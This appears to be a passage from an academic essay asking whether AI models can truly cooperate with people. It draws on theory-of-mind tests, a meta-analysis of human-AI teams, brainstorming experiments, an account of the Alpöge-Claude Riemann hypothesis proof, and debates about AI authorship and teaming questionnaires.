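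The model's reasoning matters because it becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next words. GPT-4 Turbo did worse at Hanabi without the step for interpreting its partner, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better when researchers reminded it what Mary knew. Experiments like these, in which researchers change the text and see whether the model's choices change, are better evidence than the text alone.

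### Pattern-matching, and which accounts it threatens

A sceptic could say that all of this is just pattern-matching. The weaker form of this objection is that models rely on familiar features of a story or game, as GPT-3.5 seems to have done with the mislabelled bag. Researchers can test this by changing the details or inventing new games. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success as a tailor and a surgeon is evidence against the objection, at least for that model, but GPT-5's trouble with stories like Mary's suggests that newer models still have some unreliable habits.

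The stronger form of the objection is that even a model that never made a mistake in predicting Ruth would only be processing patterns in text and would have no real idea of what she thinks.

One reply is that an internal state should be judged by what it does. Suppose a model has a state that changes when Ruth learns something, helps the model predict what she will do, and leads it to tell her what she is missing. That state functions as a belief about Ruth, so it seems arbitrary to deny that it is one just because the model learned from text. Searle, who thinks mental states are biological, would still deny it. But even if the reply is right, the state has to function this way reliably. A model that represents Mary as unaware of the mould but still predicts that she will report it has, at best, part of what is needed.

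How much this dispute matters depends on which account of cooperation one uses. It hardly matters for Dafoe and his colleagues, because they define cooperation by its results. The simplest creature that Butterfill and Pacherie describe only has to recognise what others are trying to do, which is a much lower standard than understanding their beliefs.

Bratman, Levesque and his colleagues, and Grosz and Kraus all describe cooperation as requiring partners to have beliefs about each other's intentions and about what they both know. If a state counts as a belief because of how it functions, a model could meet those requirements by keeping track of its partner reliably. Otherwise, no improvement in test scores would be enough to meet them.

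Zhang and Varshney would not be persuaded either way, because they require partners to recognise each other as conscious subjects. On Gilbert's account, partners must also be able to owe each other something, and a model could understand Ruth perfectly without owing her anything.

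## Results and first-hand reports of human-AI work

People who work with a model mostly judge it by what they get done with it and what the work is like. This evidence comes from real people, unlike tests with simulated users, but relating it to cooperation takes some care.

### Better than either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system each did a task alone, and how well they did it together. The AI helped people if the two together did better than people alone. If only the score matters, the combination was worth having only if it did better than both people alone and the AI alone.

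The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If people's scores on a test typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.64 means a gain of 6.4 points.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for choosing between options | −0.27 |
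| The same, for creating something | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

The AI systems usually helped people, but on average it would have been better to leave the task to either the person or the AI, whichever did it better alone. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, so the gain on those tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and tasks that involved choosing was statistically significant.

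Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with experiments on two tasks, and an AI system was right 73% of the time on each. I have added a column for how often the person, the AI system, or both would have been right if their mistakes were unrelated.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
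| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

The last column shows the accuracy people would reach if they always knew whether to trust their own answer or the AI's. The highest achievable accuracy is probably lower, because people and AI systems find some of the same cases hard. People working with the AI came within five points of that figure on the birds but fell nineteen points short on the reviews, where they did little better than chance on their own and sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

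In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision. The AI typically had no chance to adjust to the person, so most of these experiments tested advice rather than collaboration. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their results were better on average (g = 0.22), but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

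The experiments are also older than any current model. Models now outperform people at many more tasks, so if the same pattern holds, adding a person will lower the score more often than it did in 2023. But the analysis left out tasks that neither partner could do alone, and working together should help most on those.

### A partner for brainstorming

In McAuliffe (2026), *Q&A: Are humans or AI better creative partners?*, Roger Beaty and Clin Lai describe a Penn State experiment that compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with a chatbot. The partners took turns thinking of original uses for everyday objects, such as a brick or a fork, and also wrote stories.

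The human pairs came up with about 10 uses per object, and the human-chatbot pairs about 12. The chatbot's ideas were about four times as long, at 13 words to 3. The human-chatbot pairs seemed more original only until the researchers accounted for the extra words.

The human pairs' ideas were more varied. This is partly to be expected, because 72 people shared the same kind of partner while every human pair was different. But the human pairs' ideas also grew further apart over time, more than the ideas of people working with a chatbot did, and a shared partner doesn't explain that as easily. Lai suggests that people may have been less engaged when they worked with the AI.

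*Two-player Alternate Uses Test* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that explanation. When people said they had left some of the thinking to their partner, their ideas were less original, but only if the partner was human. People's originality with GPT-4 was statistically equivalent to that with another person. This is compatible with the Penn State result, since people can each have original ideas that resemble one another's.

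### Rewriting an idea or asking about it

The effect of an AI partner also depends on what it does. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) asked 486 people to think of new uses for car sensors. Some had no help, and some refined their idea with an ordinary chat model. Others had a model that asked them questions, gave them tips, or rewrote the idea for them. Car industry experts rated the ideas, a program measured how similar they were, and participants reported how much the ideas felt like their own.

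The model that rewrote ideas improved their quality substantially, but it also made them more alike and left people feeling less ownership of them. The models that asked questions or gave tips also improved quality, without these drawbacks. A second experiment, in which 640 people thought of new products, supported the findings.

Whether the loss of variety matters depends on what the ideas are for. Suppose a company collects a hundred ideas and will build one. If a model raises every idea from 5 out of 10 to 6 but makes them all similar, the best idea the company can choose is a 6, while a more varied set with a lower average might contain a 9. The loss matters less to Ruth, who just wants a better idea for Tom's party, although she may care whether the idea still feels like hers.

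A model that asks questions leaves more of the work to the person and looks more like a partner. The trial didn't compare the model with a printed card of good questions, which might have helped just as much, so the results don't show how much people gained from the model's responses to what they had written.

Rewriting is riskier if the model can't tell when the original was better. In Hong's November 2026 tests of models on Epoch AI's own work, the models preferred their own output to better human work. On research tasks, they also relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. The models misjudged when to trust people's work, much as people in the older experiments often misjudged when to trust an AI. Such a model could reply to every suggestion Ruth makes and still discard the good ones.

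### Why the score doesn't settle it

Two people can produce a better result together than either would alone, even without cooperating. Suppose Ann guesses that 24 guests will come to a party and Bob guesses 38. They have never met, but Ruth asks them both and takes the average, which is 31. If 30 guests come, the average is much closer than either guess, because Ann guessed too low and Bob too high, and their errors mostly cancel.

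Good results can also come largely from a fixed procedure. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026) included a condition in which one AI agent proposed a solution and a second scored it out of 10 and suggested improvements. They repeated this until the second agent gave a 10. The agents responded to each other, but the researchers had decided in advance who would propose, who would criticise and when they would stop. A good result shows that the procedure works, but not whether either agent would have helped the other without it.

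Poor results are no better as evidence that partners didn't cooperate. A parent and a small child can cooperate to bake a cake even if the parent would have made a better one alone, which would be a failure by the meta-analysis's standard. Results are more informative about cooperation when researchers change one thing about how the partners interact and keep the rest the same, as Maier and colleagues tried to do.

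### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement, in which Alpöge describes what he and Claude each contributed.

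Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, which behave somewhat like ordinary numbers but are built from polynomials. One proof uses multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point. For example, you can tell that x² is zero twice at x = 0 because its derivative is also zero there. Finding anything similar for whole numbers is hard because they can't be differentiated in the ordinary sense.

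Alpöge says he had himself and Claude work on combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and guided them to a similar situation for the primes. This led them to try repeating an operation called a theta lift, with each repetition imitating multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude then suggested √X repetitions, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of moments that left him in awe, and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

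He also admits that he has little mastery of some of the advanced theory in the proof. For the parts where Claude is the expert, he partly paraphrases Claude's own summary, which he warns might make no sense.

The proof is nevertheless correct. Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 17 million lines passed four checks, one of which used a second, independently written checking program.

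Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone, and that Alpöge drove "a deeply collaborative process". That fits Alpöge's account, but we can't tell from one success how far Claude would have got without him. Anthropic describes an earlier case in which Claude found a new result related to the hypothesis while its human collaborator, Jarred, mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude had other agents look for errors and prove the result again from scratch, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. So Claude can do new mathematics with very little mathematical guidance, though this doesn't show that it could have proved the Riemann hypothesis that way.

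Even the encouragement may have contributed, because it seems to have helped Claude get past its initial doubt that it could make progress. Mowshowitz reports that Claude put the chance of an effort like Alpöge's succeeding within forty days at 0.05%, and a partner with that estimate has good reason to stop early.

### What Alpöge's account is evidence for

Of the five conditions, the account gives the strongest evidence for mutual responsiveness. Alpöge's choice of setting led to the chain of theta lifts, Claude worked out how long the chain should be, and the next steps built on that. The account also shows mutual support in a practical sense, since Claude supplied expertise that Alpöge lacked and Alpöge supplied a direction.

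It is less clear how much common ground Alpöge and Claude had, because Alpöge announced the proof before he understood all of it, and the computer check let him rely on Claude's part without following it. On Grosz and Kraus's account, this isn't necessarily a failure. But it is hard to say which parts of the proof were like the lasagne, which Dan could make his own way, and which were like the dessert he and Kate made together.

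The account is weaker evidence about goals and commitment. Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since his student days. Claude worked towards the same result, but it might have done so because it was given the task. It is also unclear from the announcement whether Claude would have kept going without him, or told him before giving up.

The account also comes from one person, Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude. People are more likely to write about a collaboration that proved a famous conjecture than about one that produced nothing. And where Alpöge relied on Claude's summary of the work, his description of who did what comes partly from Claude.

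### Who counts as an author

The proof came during a dispute about whether an AI system can be an author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses and thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit and responsibility for people. Not all companies have followed it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still lists its researchers.

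David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that an author has traditionally been the person who had the idea, wrote the text, takes responsibility for it, can answer questions about it, and would be embarrassed by a mistake. A model can write the text and often answer the questions, but it is unclear what it would mean for Claude to be embarrassed.

Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. The scientists who use them must therefore oversee their work, disclose what the agents did and answer for the results. But the person who must answer for a proof may not understand it. Hexagon, a new site for mathematics papers, deals with this by requiring someone to take responsibility for each paper and to disclose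 how much of it they understand.

Some results may also not need a human author. The mathematician Timothy Gowers points out that nobody credited a person with OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. He thinks this was right, even though the model drew on difficult mathematics developed by people.

Authorship is a poor test of cooperation. A laboratory technician can work closely with a scientist for months without being listed as an author, and two coauthors may have written separate halves and barely spoken. Pennock's argument is relevant to commitment in Gilbert's sense, because a partner who can't be at fault can't owe anyone an explanation. But it doesn't count against the looser accounts, on which Claude could have been Alpöge's partner without being answerable for the proof.

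### The feeling of being a team

Alpöge writes that he and Claude "have had a great time together". Feelings like this are easier to study when many people answer the same questions, as in the two questionnaires by Attig and colleagues. The questionnaire on cooperativity has 14 statements, such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." The one on being a team has nine, three of them about the respondent's own contribution. People respond on a scale from 1 to 6.

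In the first of the three studies, 94 students played the card game Hanabi with another person and with two programs. One program followed rules based on how people play, and the other had learned by playing with the rule-based program. On average, the students rated the person's cooperativity at 4.1, the rule-based program's at 3.7 and the learning program's at 2.4. However, the students learned whether their partner was human before they gave their ratings, so the gap between the person and the rule-based program may partly reflect what they think of machines.

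That gap was small, so a program that follows fixed rules for a card game seemed almost as cooperative as a person, although few philosophers would say it shared an intention with anyone. In another of the studies, 133 drivers of electric cars rated a trip planner, and their answers to the different statements were consistent with each other. Attig and colleagues didn't ask these drivers about being a team, because they think the planner has too little agency for that. So people can give consistent ratings of cooperativity to something that hardly anyone would call a partner.

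The ratings also correlated with how competent people thought the partner was (0.74 on average), so a high rating may partly reflect perceived skill. Some overlap makes sense, since an incompetent partner is seldom much help.

The questionnaires are better evidence about the person. On Ludwig's account, it matters whether Ruth sees herself and her assistant as doing something together, and her answers bear directly on that. But the three statements about one's own contribution were the least reliable part of the team questionnaire. In the card game, people's answers to them were often inconsistent with each other, whatever kind of partner they had.
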